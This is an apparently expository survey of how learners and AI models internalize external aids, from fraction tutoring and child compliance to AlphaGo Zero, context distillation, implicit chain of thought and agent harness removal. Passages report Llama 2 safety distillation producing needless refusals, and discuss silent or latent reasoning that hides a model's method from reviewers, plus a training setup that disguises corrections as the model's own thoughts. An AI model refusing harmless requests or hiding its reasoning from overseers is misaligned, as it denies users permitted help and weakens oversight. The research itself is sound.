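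People in the second trial who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the AI, other differences between them could explain this gap, although the groups had scored similarly on the pretest.

The control group in these trials had just practiced 11 or 12 fraction problems without help, so the AI group may have done worse because it missed that practice, not because using the AI did harm. Adding a third group that spent the same time on something unrelated could distinguish between these explanations. If that group did as badly as the AI group, lost practice would be enough to explain the result. If it did better, using the AI must have done some harm, perhaps by making unaided work feel slow, as Liu and colleagues suggest. They also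 tested people immediately after a single short session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Another weakness of online trials is that some participants use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. In a trial that only asks people not to use AI, secret use could exaggerate or hide the gap between groups, depending on which group cheats more.

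Help written by AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints. The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite contests that forbid AI. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to extend their practice rather than replace it, or perhaps such capable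 programmers improve however they practice.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford review, counted 52 causal papers on AI in schools in November, up from 20 in March. Five of the new papers studied students in American schools, where the earlier review had found none, but the reviewers still warn against generalizing to American schools as a whole. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Meta-analyses are not yet reliable enough to settle the question. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in the meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reported a benefit.

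### Rules that children keep when the parent leaves

A parent's reminders support a child's conduct much as a list supports memory, and researchers can run a removal test on them too. In the 1990s the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska watched mothers ask small children to put away toys, and forbid them to touch some attractive toys on a shelf. She distinguished two kinds of obedience. In *committed compliance*, the child treats the task as if it were her own and keeps going without reminders. In *situational compliance*, the child cooperates but needs her mother to keep prompting her. In Wertsch's terms, the child who needs prompting may have mastered the rule without appropriating it.

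Kochanska and Nazan Aksan published a study of about a hundred mothers and their two- and three-year-olds in 1995. They also observed the children after the mothers had left the room. Children who had shown more committed compliance followed their mother's rules better when alone, but situational compliance did not predict this. A mother who judged only by whether her child put the toys away could therefore have misjudged how the child would behave without her.

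The study does not show that the children kept the rule because they embraced it. A cautious child with good self-control might obey wholeheartedly and also behave well alone, whatever she thought of the rule. Kochanska's later work makes this somewhat more plausible, because more fearful children showed more committed compliance with prohibitions. She also found that children committed themselves more readily to leaving something alone than to a long chore such as tidying up. Checking one's work is more like the chore, because it takes effort every time.

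### Conditions that favor internalization

The best evidence that expecting to lose the aid helps comes from the copying experiments, because the researchers randomly chose who was warned. Liu and colleagues told people they would have the AI assistant for some of the problems, but didn't say when they would lose it. A new trial could easily tell a random half of the AI users at the start that they will have to solve the last three problems alone, and test whether they ask for more hints and fewer answers than the other half.

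The Turkish school experiment supports *effortful use*. Students randomly assigned to get hints did better on the test than those who could get answers. But the hint group did no better than students without AI, so effort may only preserve what ordinary practice would have taught. More effort is also not always better, since the programmers who kept sending their errors back to the assistant took the longest and scored the lowest.

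Whether a learner internalizes an aid probably also depends on whether she can imagine its steps. An abacus shows every stage of a calculation as a movement of beads, so a child can rehearse those movements in her head. A pocket calculator shows only the result, so even someone who has used one for years has no procedure to picture. A chatbot can resemble either device, depending on whether it gives a bare answer or a worked solution. The evidence for this condition is one successful case, the abacus, and a plausible contrast with the calculator. A proper test would teach two groups of children with devices that give the same answers, only one of which shows its workings, and then take both devices away.

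*Endorsement of the rule* has only correlational support from Kochanska's work, but it may explain why warning students about a test without the chatbot does not always help. The warning gives a student a reason to learn the method only if she cares how she does on the test.

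## From game search to prompts trained into weights, 1959 to 2024

Children who learn the mental abacus start with real beads and end up calculating without them. In 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that changed in a similar way. The program could judge a position quickly from features of the board, or slowly by looking ahead through possible moves. Samuel had it adjust its quick judgments to agree with its slow ones.

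Tsilivis and colleagues describe a version that looks two moves ahead. The program gives each position s a quick score h(s), which is a weighted sum of features. For each of its own moves a, it finds the lowest score the opponent can force with a reply b, then takes the highest of these scores. The result is max_a min_b h(s_ab), where s_ab is the position after both moves. Suppose the quick score is 2, and the three available moves lead to scores of 1, 4 and −3 after the opponent's best replies. The search gives 4, so the program changes its weights to bring the quick score closer to 4. Because the search uses the same quick scores to rate the positions it reaches, better quick scores also improve the next search.

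### Networks that learn from search

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber built a version of this cycle with a neural network, which they called *expert iteration*. A search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training makes the network more likely to choose those moves without a search, and the improved network then guides the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the method needs both parts because a search can plan a strong move in one position, but a network is needed to generalize to others.

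Anthony and his colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their basic search simulated 10,000 games before each move. They trained a network to copy this search, and the network won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. An earlier attempt with Atari games had produced networks much weaker than the search they copied, even with 800,000 examples.

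A network trained to copy how often the search had explored each move played better than one trained to copy only the move the search finally chose, although the two were about equally good at predicting that move. Exploration counts show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on the positions where a mistake would badly hurt the chances of winning.

Adding the search back still helped. Search guided by the trained network beat the basic search in 97% of games. Over further rounds of training, networks without search began to outperform earlier networks that used it.

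Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same method for Go in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and used no human games. Its network produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. At each turn, a search refines p into better probabilities, π, and the program plays against itself until the game has a winner, z. Training minimizes (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This brings v closer to the result of the game and p closer to the probabilities from the search. A successor, AlphaZero, applied the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

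After 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers held a tournament that included the network playing without search. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
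| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search, so a lot of skill had moved into the weights. But search added another 2,130 points, enough for the full program to beat its own network in almost every game.

The retained share would be misleading here. The untrained program played randomly even with search, so search added almost nothing before training, and the share would be far above 1. Yet the trained program still needed search to play its best. The network's training target also kept changing, because the search improved whenever the network did.

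AlphaGo Zero learned differently from a child whose tutor already knows how to build the pyramid. DeepMind (2017), which built the program, wrote that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher". Its support consisted of the rules of Go, a search procedure written by people, and extra computation.

### What exact internalization would require

Tsilivis and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to illustrate their strict definition of internalization. The retrained model must match the output of a slower procedure on every input, h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x), in less time. In AlphaGo Zero, the slow procedure P is self-play with search. P may query the old model but may not change its weights, because otherwise training itself could count as the procedure. The old and new models must also belong to the same class, such as networks of the same design.

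AlphaGo Zero's network would satisfy this definition only if, in every position, it gave exactly the probabilities that its earlier version reached by searching and correctly predicted the winner of the game that followed. By contrast, a learner retains some benefit whenever its retained share is above zero.

A model that meets the strict definition has a retained share of exactly 1, because it scores the same alone after training as it did earlier with support, but a model with a share of 1 does not necessarily meet the definition. The first Hex networks failed to predict the search's chosen move in nearly half of positions, and the final one played about as well as the search without copying its every move.

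Tsilivis and colleagues also offer a looser definition, which covers most of the cases they study. It requires only that the two systems' average losses on a given range of tasks differ by no more than a small amount ε:

|E[ℓ(h_θ′(x), y)] − E[ℓ(P(h_θ)(x), y)]| ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer and ℓ measures how bad an error is. Two systems can meet this condition while making different mistakes. That may be good enough for a game player, but not for a developer who added a checking procedure to prevent one particular kind of failure.

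### The same cycle as a plan for safety

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed using a similar cycle, known as *iterated distillation and amplification*, to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Suppose an inspector has an hour to decide whether the plans for a large hospital meet the fire code. She cannot read them all, but she can ask copies of an AI model whether each floor has two exits and whether each door is wide enough, and then combine the answers. In this amplification step, the inspector and the copies together can do more than either could alone. In the distillation step, developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The inspector then gets copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions.

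The proposal is meant to improve safety by having a person direct the work that produces each training target. Developers would not need a simple score for success, which a model might learn to raise in ways nobody intended. The inspector can also build on answers from a model she helped train in the previous round.

One objection is that some problems may not divide into parts that a person can handle quickly. Another is that distillation is inexact, as the Go and Hex results show, so a small error in one round can enter the answers that the next round relies on. AlphaGo Zero was protected against this because the rules of Go determined who won each game, and the program adopted a new network only if it beat the current one. No such rules determine the right answer to a question that no person can answer directly. The 2018 experiments could not settle these doubts because they used small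 algorithmic problems, with a simple program in place of the person.

### Training a prompt into the weights

A prompt can improve a language model's answers without changing its weights, but the improvement disappears when the prompt is removed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt worked well but took up much of the text the model could read at once. So they introduced *context distillation*, which trains the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it.

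Training a model to imitate a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt to read. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list predicts 64 next. Training on the list instead teaches the model that such texts are common, which does not make it likely to begin a new text with 64.

For context distillation, the researchers put the prompt in front of a large number of other texts, half of them general training data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. At each point in a text, they recorded the probabilities that the prompted model gave to its 50 likeliest next pieces. They then removed the prompt and trained the model to give the same probabilities without it. The objective was to minimize

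L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, p₀ is the original model with its weights frozen, and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another: D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero only when the two sets match.

For example, suppose a model begins its reply with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% when it has the prompt. Without the prompt, the figures are 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If training moves the unprompted figures to 75% and 25%, the divergence falls to about 0.007. As in Hex, the learner copies the whole set of probabilities, not just the most likely choice.

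The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a more general method. A "teacher" sees a task with detailed instructions and writes an answer. A "student" with the same starting weights sees a shorter prompt, or only the task, and learns to produce the teacher's answer. The developer can also cut the teacher's written reasoning from the answer, so the student learns to answer without writing out those steps.

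One experiment used ten language tasks and scored answers by how much they overlapped with reference answers. The teacher scored 43.4 with instructions. The student, which saw no instructions, scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards. The retained share is (34.7 − 9.0) ÷ (43.4 − 9.0), or about 0.75.

Another experiment comes closer to having a control. The model had to translate English questions into database queries, and the teacher's prompt included eight solved examples. The teacher got 28.2% right. Distillation raised the student's score from 0.3% to 27.9%, a retained share of 0.99. A model trained directly on the same eight examples reached only 18.9%, but direct training still gave about two thirds of the original benefit. Distillation also used many additional practice questions, so the remaining third may not all be due to the prompt.

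A student model can also learn the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform a different task for each index number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student largely ignored the number and chose the task from the text. Mixing the texts during training mostly solved the problem.

### Rules of conduct

Meta used context distillation to make its Llama 2 chat models safer (*Llama 2*, 2023). The developers added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to requests designed to provoke harmful answers, recorded the model's answers, and then trained the model on those answers without the instruction. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this method from Llama 2 to recent attempts to train skill files into agents.

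The instruction sometimes made the model refuse unnecessarily. In one example, a user asks for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked, and the model refuses to spread misinformation. Applying the method to ordinary requests led to more of these refusals, so Meta used it only on provocative ones. Even then, it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague warnings. Meta therefore had another model score both answers and kept the new one only if it scored higher.

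The published results do not show how much of the instruction Llama 2 had internalized. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta's evaluations still used a safety prompt, which Meta later released as the default. Testing the model without the prompt could not alone have isolated the effect of distillation, because the model had other safety training.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method that teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety policies and also trains them to reason about the relevant parts before answering. The developers first put a policy in the prompt and have a model reason about it and answer. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train on both the reasoning and the answer. In a second stage, as the AI safety organization BlueDot Impact explains, a judge model scores new answers against the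 policy, and these scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

Llama 2 learned to answer as if an instruction were present, whereas OpenAI's models learn to recall the rule and apply it in writing, much as Galperin's pupils recited the steps after the teacher turned the card face down. The method may save little time, since the model now writes out what it used to read, but developers can inspect the written reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports that the models became harder to trick into breaking the rules and refused fewer harmless requests. The method did not require people to write example reasoning or answers.

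### Learning from the model's own attempts

These methods train a model to work without the prompt, but on text that it did not write without the prompt. When it later answers without the prompt, it may choose a different word early on and then have to continue from a beginning unlike any in its training. *On-policy* distillation addresses this problem by having the model, as the student, write an answer without the prompt. The teacher, which sees the prompt, gives probabilities for the next piece of text at each point in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

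Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, cite work from 2024 as an early example of on-policy distillation and give the objective for the version with a prompt:

L = E_x[KL(g_θ(y | x) ‖ f(y | x, c))]

Here x is the task, y the answer, c the prompt, g_θ the student and f the teacher. The student now comes first in the divergence, reversing the order that Askell and colleagues used. Their order penalizes the student most for rarely writing what the prompted model often writes. The largest penalties are now for often writing what the prompted model would almost never write, so the student can settle on one of several good ways to answer.

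The Hex researchers had already done something similar. After the first round of copying, they collected 300,000 positions from the network's own games and used the search to choose moves for them. The network gained 120 Elo points, though some of that gain may have come from having more data.

The on-policy objective applies only to the student's answers without the prompt, so it does not determine how the student will behave if someone puts the prompt back.

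## Removing written reasoning steps, 2023 to 2026

Context distillation removes text that a developer wrote, but models also rely on text they write themselves. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It often makes the answer more accurate, because the model can read each finished step while it works on the next, but writing it takes time. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train models to answer just as accurately without it.

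*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an early method that used several models. A teacher model wrote out its reasoning steps, and an emulator model learned to predict the teacher's internal states from the problem alone. A student model could then use the predicted states in place of the written steps.

### Deleting steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, needed only one model. They trained it on problems with complete written solutions. Then they deleted the first few *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from every solution and trained it further. They repeated this until only the answer remained. If a solution has steps z₁ to z_m and the researchers have deleted the first s, training minimizes

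−log p(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x),

where x is the problem and y the answer.

The paper's example is 12 × 34. A pupil might work out 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then add the results to get 408. The model reads and writes every number backwards, starting with the ones digit, because that makes the digits easier to predict. The table shows three of the seven stages.

| Tokens deleted | Problem | Written steps | Answer |
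|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

In the middle row, the model writes 360 and then 408, so it has to account for the 48 without writing it. In the last row, it has to answer without writing either product.

Deng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, a tiny model that was already old in 2024. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers took about 246 tokens of written steps. After these steps were gradually removed, the model got 99% of the products right without writing any, and was 11 times as fast as a model that wrote them. The same model trained only on problems and answers got 0%, which leaves little doubt that the written steps made the difference.

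On grade-school word problems, the benefit was smaller and varied by model. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after gradual removal and 38% after direct training. Gradual removal therefore kept 13 of the 30 points that written steps added over direct training, or 43% of that gain. By the same calculation, GPT-2 Small kept 61%. Phi-3, a much stronger model with written steps, kept only 7%, a gain of three points on about 1,300 test problems, which could be chance.

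Training was also fragile. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, but only one solved the task. On seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 tokens instead of eight per pass through the data made training fail. Deng and colleagues made training more stable partly by deleting extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the model trained on some shorter solutions before the next stage.

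The order of removal also mattered. The worked examples on electric circuits dropped their last step first, but with models, removing steps from the end worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread the computation for the early steps across the whole problem as it reads, whereas the last steps depend on earlier ones and leave few positions for computing them.

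Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied why direct training fails. They used a two-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. On four-digit numbers, it reached 100% accuracy with gradual removal of the written steps and less than 1% with direct training. The directly trained network learned the digits near the ends of the product but never the middle four, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. A 12-layer network failed in the same way. The researchers then trained a network without written steps but gave it the extra task of keeping a running sum that a simple formula could read from its internal states. This network also learned to multiply, so help with intermediate results does not have to be text.

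### Mixed results outside arithmetic

Psychologists sometimes call quick, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use "System 2" for any method that has a model write intermediate text. They ran several such methods on a Llama 2 model, discarded the intermediate text, and kept mainly the answers that were the same across repeated attempts. Then they trained the model to give those answers directly.

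| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering trivia despite a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with people on the better of two replies | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solving grade-school word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

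A control weakens the result for joining letters, which looks the most impressive. When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%, so more than half of the 68-point gain needed no intermediate text. For coin flips, the same control scored 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model, so the gain there seems to come from the intermediate text.

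Yu and colleagues removed all the written steps at once, and their model retained nothing for word problems. Deng and colleagues removed the steps gradually, and Mistral 7B scored 51%. The amount of training data and the choice of model, rather than the pace of removal, could explain most of this gap. Deng and colleagues trained on about 378,000 examples, compared with about 7,500 for Yu and colleagues, and Mistral had reached 38% through direct training alone on the larger set.

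### Counting around a circle

Tsilivis and colleagues use a strict definition of internalization, which requires identical output on every input. They tested gradually removing the written reasoning steps on a task whose difficulty they could adjust. The network reads a list of numbers and keeps a running total modulo n, so the total returns to 0 whenever it reaches n, like the hours on a clock. With n = 7 and the inputs 5, 4 and 6, the running totals are 5, 2 and 1. The lists had 15, 20 or 25 numbers, and the researchers scored only the final total.

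The researchers compared three kinds of training. In direct training, each example contained the inputs and the final total. In chain-of-thought training, each example also contained every running total, and the network had to write these out when tested. In internalization training, the examples at first contained every running total, and the researchers then removed these one by one, starting with the earliest. They repeated each setting with 30 random starting points and counted a run as successful if it ended above 95% accuracy.

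Direct training failed, chain-of-thought training succeeded, and internalization training often succeeded. Each internalization run either solved the task or ended with accuracy no better than guessing. Success also depended on the network's shape. When the researchers kept the total number of weights about the same, wide networks with four layers did better than narrower ones with ten or 25. Even a single layer sometimes succeeded. The networks apparently combined many numbers at once instead of adding one per layer, which would have taken about 25 layers for the 25 silent steps. The comparison is imperfect because the 25-layer networks also had fewer attention heads in each layer. Attention heads select which earlier tokens to use, and having more of them helped in a separate experiment.

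Counters with a prime n were the hardest to internalize. Networks failed more often with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. To count modulo 15, it can count modulo 3 and modulo 5. If the remainders are 2 and 4, the total must be 14. They prove that a network can do this with a width that grows with 3 + 5 = 8. A counter modulo 13 cannot be split this way because 13 is prime. This does not explain why 16 was easier than 13. Their construction cannot split 16 either, because it is a power of a single prime, and it needs more width for 16 than for 13.

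Silent counting also worked less well on unfamiliar inputs. In training, every number was equally likely, but one test used mostly large numbers. Networks that wrote out their running totals did almost as well on this test as on ordinary lists, while those that had internalized the totals often did much worse, even when they were nearly perfect on ordinary lists. In the two runs plotted stage by stage, for n = 3 and n = 4, accuracy on these lists fell progressively as the researchers removed more totals.

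### Correct shortcuts and false ones

The networks may have found a *shortcut solution*, which reproduces a many-step process with far fewer layers than steps (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*). Suppose a network reads 25 digits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether the number of 1s is odd. It could start with "even" and switch its answer at each 1. A shortcut is to add all the digits at once and check whether the sum is odd.

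This shortcut is correct for every list, but a network may learn it only for the sums it has seen. If zeros and ones are equally likely, about one training list in 500 contains 20 or more ones. In a test where 80% of the digits are ones, more than half the lists contain that many. A network that updates its answer digit by digit needs only one simple rule, whatever the sum. Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts networks learned were brittle on unfamiliar inputs, including lists of a new length.

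A network can also learn a shortcut that gives wrong answers to some problems. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to solve chains of equations without writing any steps. One such chain is a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. A network can find c by combining the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This fails if the second equation is b = 12 − a, because the 6 and the 2 must then be subtracted.

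When the training problems had their equations shuffled, the network seemed to rely on stringing numbers together. On five-step problems with the equations in order, it got 92% right if no equation subtracted a variable, 20% if one did and 4% if two did. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had the same weakness when told to answer directly. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Galperin had seen a similar risk in children who shorten an action without understanding what the omitted steps did.

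When the equations always came in the order of calculation, however, the network worked through them step by step internally, without writing the steps out. It solved every problem of up to five steps and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which were longer than any in training. It learned to do this through direct training, perhaps because the training set included problems with only one or two steps.

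### Why the steps help in training

Two proofs from 2026 use a puzzle that is very hard to learn directly. For example, a lamp might be connected to 30 switches and light when an odd number of 16 secret ones are on. There are about 145 million possible sets of 16 switches. A learner who has found 15 of the secret switches still cannot predict the lamp better than chance, because the last one can always reverse the result. Training normally improves a network through small changes that each make it slightly more accurate, but in this puzzle a partly correct guess brings no improvement.

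The written steps divide this search into small parts. The first step is the state of one secret switch, the second is whether an odd number of the first two secret switches are on, and so on. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to write these steps and then do without them. When training removes the first step, the network must predict the second directly from the switches. It has already learned one of the two secret switches involved, so it has to find only one more. The same is true at every later stage. With high probability, the final network is right for every setting of the switches. Training time grows only as a power of the number of switches, while the number of possible sets of secret switches can grow exponentially.

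The researchers built a function for telling odd from even into the network in this proof, so the network did not have to learn one. They think this is the main reason it works on every input, unlike the networks in the counting experiments.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for networks with several layers. Their steps form a tree. With 16 secret switches, the first eight steps compare the switches in pairs, the next four combine those results, then two, then one. Training removes a whole level at a time, so it takes four stages instead of 15. In an experiment with 30 switches, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, with each layer computing one level. This is consistent with the advantage of wide networks in counting, because Huang and colleagues fixed the tree's structure in advance by assigning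 each layer its level, and training had to find which switches belonged in the tree.

Both proofs show that gradual removal can reach a solution that is hard to reach by direct training, but they do not show that the removal has to be gradual. In another counting experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues mixed examples from all the stages from the start, with a token in each that gave the length of the answer. Networks trained on the same total number of examples again learned to answer directly. Some of the training had to include intermediate totals, but the order of the stages was not essential.

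### Written and silent internalization

These models stopped writing their steps, but internalization can also add steps to what a model writes. For example, OpenAI's deliberative alignment trained models to recall safety rules in their written reasoning. Yu and colleagues mention a method that trains a model to put into a single chain of thought what it previously found by searching through many. In this *written internalization*, the model itself writes out a procedure that a prompt or a program once supplied. In *silent internalization*, the model gives the result without the steps. Deng and colleagues list this loss of readable steps among the limitations of their method.

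When an agent has learned to run tests unprompted, each run still appears in its trajectory, where a reviewer can count it. If the agent has instead learned to judge silently whether its code is correct, the reviewer sees only the verdict. Lin and colleagues detected the false shortcut because they sorted their test problems by the number of variables subtracted. If the network had written "6 + 2 − 3 + 4" as its reasoning, a reader could have seen the method in a single solution.

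Some methods remove only some of the written steps. Deng and colleagues could not remove all the steps for 11-digit multiplication, but with some of them gone, the model still got over 70% right at four times the usual speed. Readers of those solutions see only the later part of the calculation. Other methods keep a place for each step but remove its words. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes training that replaces all the tokens of a step with one *latent token*, a list of numbers that stands for no word. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains models in stages to form their own abstract tokens. These tokens give the model some extra room to calculate, but nobody can read them.

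A network trained on mixed lengths can answer directly or write out every total on request, which seems to avoid the choice between the two. But on unfamiliar lists, it did better when it wrote out the totals. Its direct answers can be wrong where the written calculation is right, so the written totals do not show how it arrives at those answers.

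## Training agents with a harness and then removing it, 2023 to 2026

The models in those experiments each answered a single question. An agent takes many steps, and its harness may add instructions, offer a tool or block an action at any step. Removing the harness therefore changes both the model's input and the actions it can take.

In 2023 two projects, FireAct and AgentTuning, trained smaller models on trajectories from stronger models such as GPT-4 working as agents. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites FireAct among earlier work on moving prompted reasoning, tool use and written reasoning steps into a model. A model trained on trajectories that contain calls to a special search tool learns to call that tool, which is a drawback if the agent will later work without the same harness. Several methods from 2026 try to keep the useful behavior without this dependence.

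### Fading skill files

ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, where the player types commands to find objects, to clean, heat or cool them, and to put them somewhere. A skill file for cleaning tasks contains instructions to find the object, clean it at a sink, and only then carry it to its destination. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts reinforcement learning with six skill files available to the model and ends it with none.

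Training has three stages. In stage s of S, the model may use at most ⌈N(S − s)/(S − 1)⌉ of its N files, where the brackets mean rounding up. With six files and three stages, the limits are 6, 3 and 0. Every ten training steps, the researchers test the model on a group of tasks matched to each file, once with skill files and once without. The difference in success is the file's *helpfulness*. They drop any file whose helpfulness is zero or negative, rank the others, and keep the most helpful ones up to the limit. Suppose the files raise success on cleaning tasks from 50% to 70% but leave heating tasks at 60%. The cleaning file stays and the heating file goes, even if the limit leaves room for both. (In the published pseudocode, the supported test uses all the files still in play, so one file can get credit for help that another gave.)

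After this training, a model with 3 billion weights completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skill files, compared with 79.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A closer control, trained the same way but without skill files, reached 78.9%. On the usual ALFWorld test of 134 tasks, chance typically shifts the difference between two models by about 4.5 points, so the 9-point lead over this control is fair but not overwhelming evidence that training with skill files helped.

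Another run kept the limit at six files until the end. Its model scored 85.9% with the files and 72.6% without them, worse than the model that had never been given any. The guidance hypothesis predicts the same for people who get feedback after every attempt, but human experiments support it only weakly.

Withdrawing files more gradually did not help. A five-stage schedule with limits of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 files reached only 71.1%, and choosing files at random within the three-stage limits gave 62.9%. Lu and colleagues report one score for each variant, and such large differences between similar schedules may partly reflect luck in training. The benefit also varied across tasks. On seven sets of questions that the model answered with a search engine, the method averaged 40.8%, against 36.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but the whole advantage came from one set, Bamboogle. On the other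 six, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged about one point higher.

The rule for dropping files resembles contingent tutoring because the learner's results determine which help remains. But Wood's tutor gave more help if the child had failed with the last help, while SKILL0 keeps a skill file only if it improves the model's results. If the model fails at heating tasks with or without the file, a contingent tutor would add help, while SKILL0 removes the file. A developer can make this comparison by running the same weights with and without the file, but a tutor could not make it with one child, who would bring what she learned in the first attempt to the second.

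The rule cannot distinguish a file that the model cannot use yet from one it no longer needs, because both have a helpfulness of zero. During training, helpfulness started low, rose and then fell back toward zero. Leont'ev's averages for the colored cards followed the same pattern, but he compared people of different ages, while this result comes from a single learner. Part of the fall may come from the method itself, though, because the model has less help to lose when fewer files are available.

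### Correcting an agent before it acts

Harness-Zero, by Ye and colleagues, avoids the problem of missing tools by translating the harness into actions the model can take without it. AI agents first build a specialized harness for each kind of task. Over three rounds, they study the tasks the model failed and add tools, skill files and rules that block common mistakes. The researchers then convert this harness into private notes for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol.

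A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, works through the training tasks with a harness that only lets it run commands. Before each response takes effect, the reviewer either approves it or replaces it with one the smaller model could have written. The researchers then fine-tune the smaller model on the resulting trajectories.

Spreadsheet tasks often include a few cells already filled in as examples. When the agent tries to finish, the specialized harness compares the old and new workbooks and doesn't let it finish if an example has changed. The reviewer cannot open the workbooks, so if the smaller model tries to finish without making this comparison, the reviewer replaces "finished" with a command that runs it. The command's result enters the trajectory, and the smaller model continues from there. The reviewer also writes the reasoning for the command as the smaller model's own thought, so the trajectory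 doesn't show that the model was told to check.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved. The app tasks use simulated applications, and in the chemistry tasks the model must name the starting materials for a given molecule. Every model except the one in the second row worked with the minimal harness alone. The averages for the two controls are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
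|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, with specialized harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained on its own successes | 31.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 31.7 |
| Trained on reviews made without the notes | 28.0 | 48.2 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Harness-Zero | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

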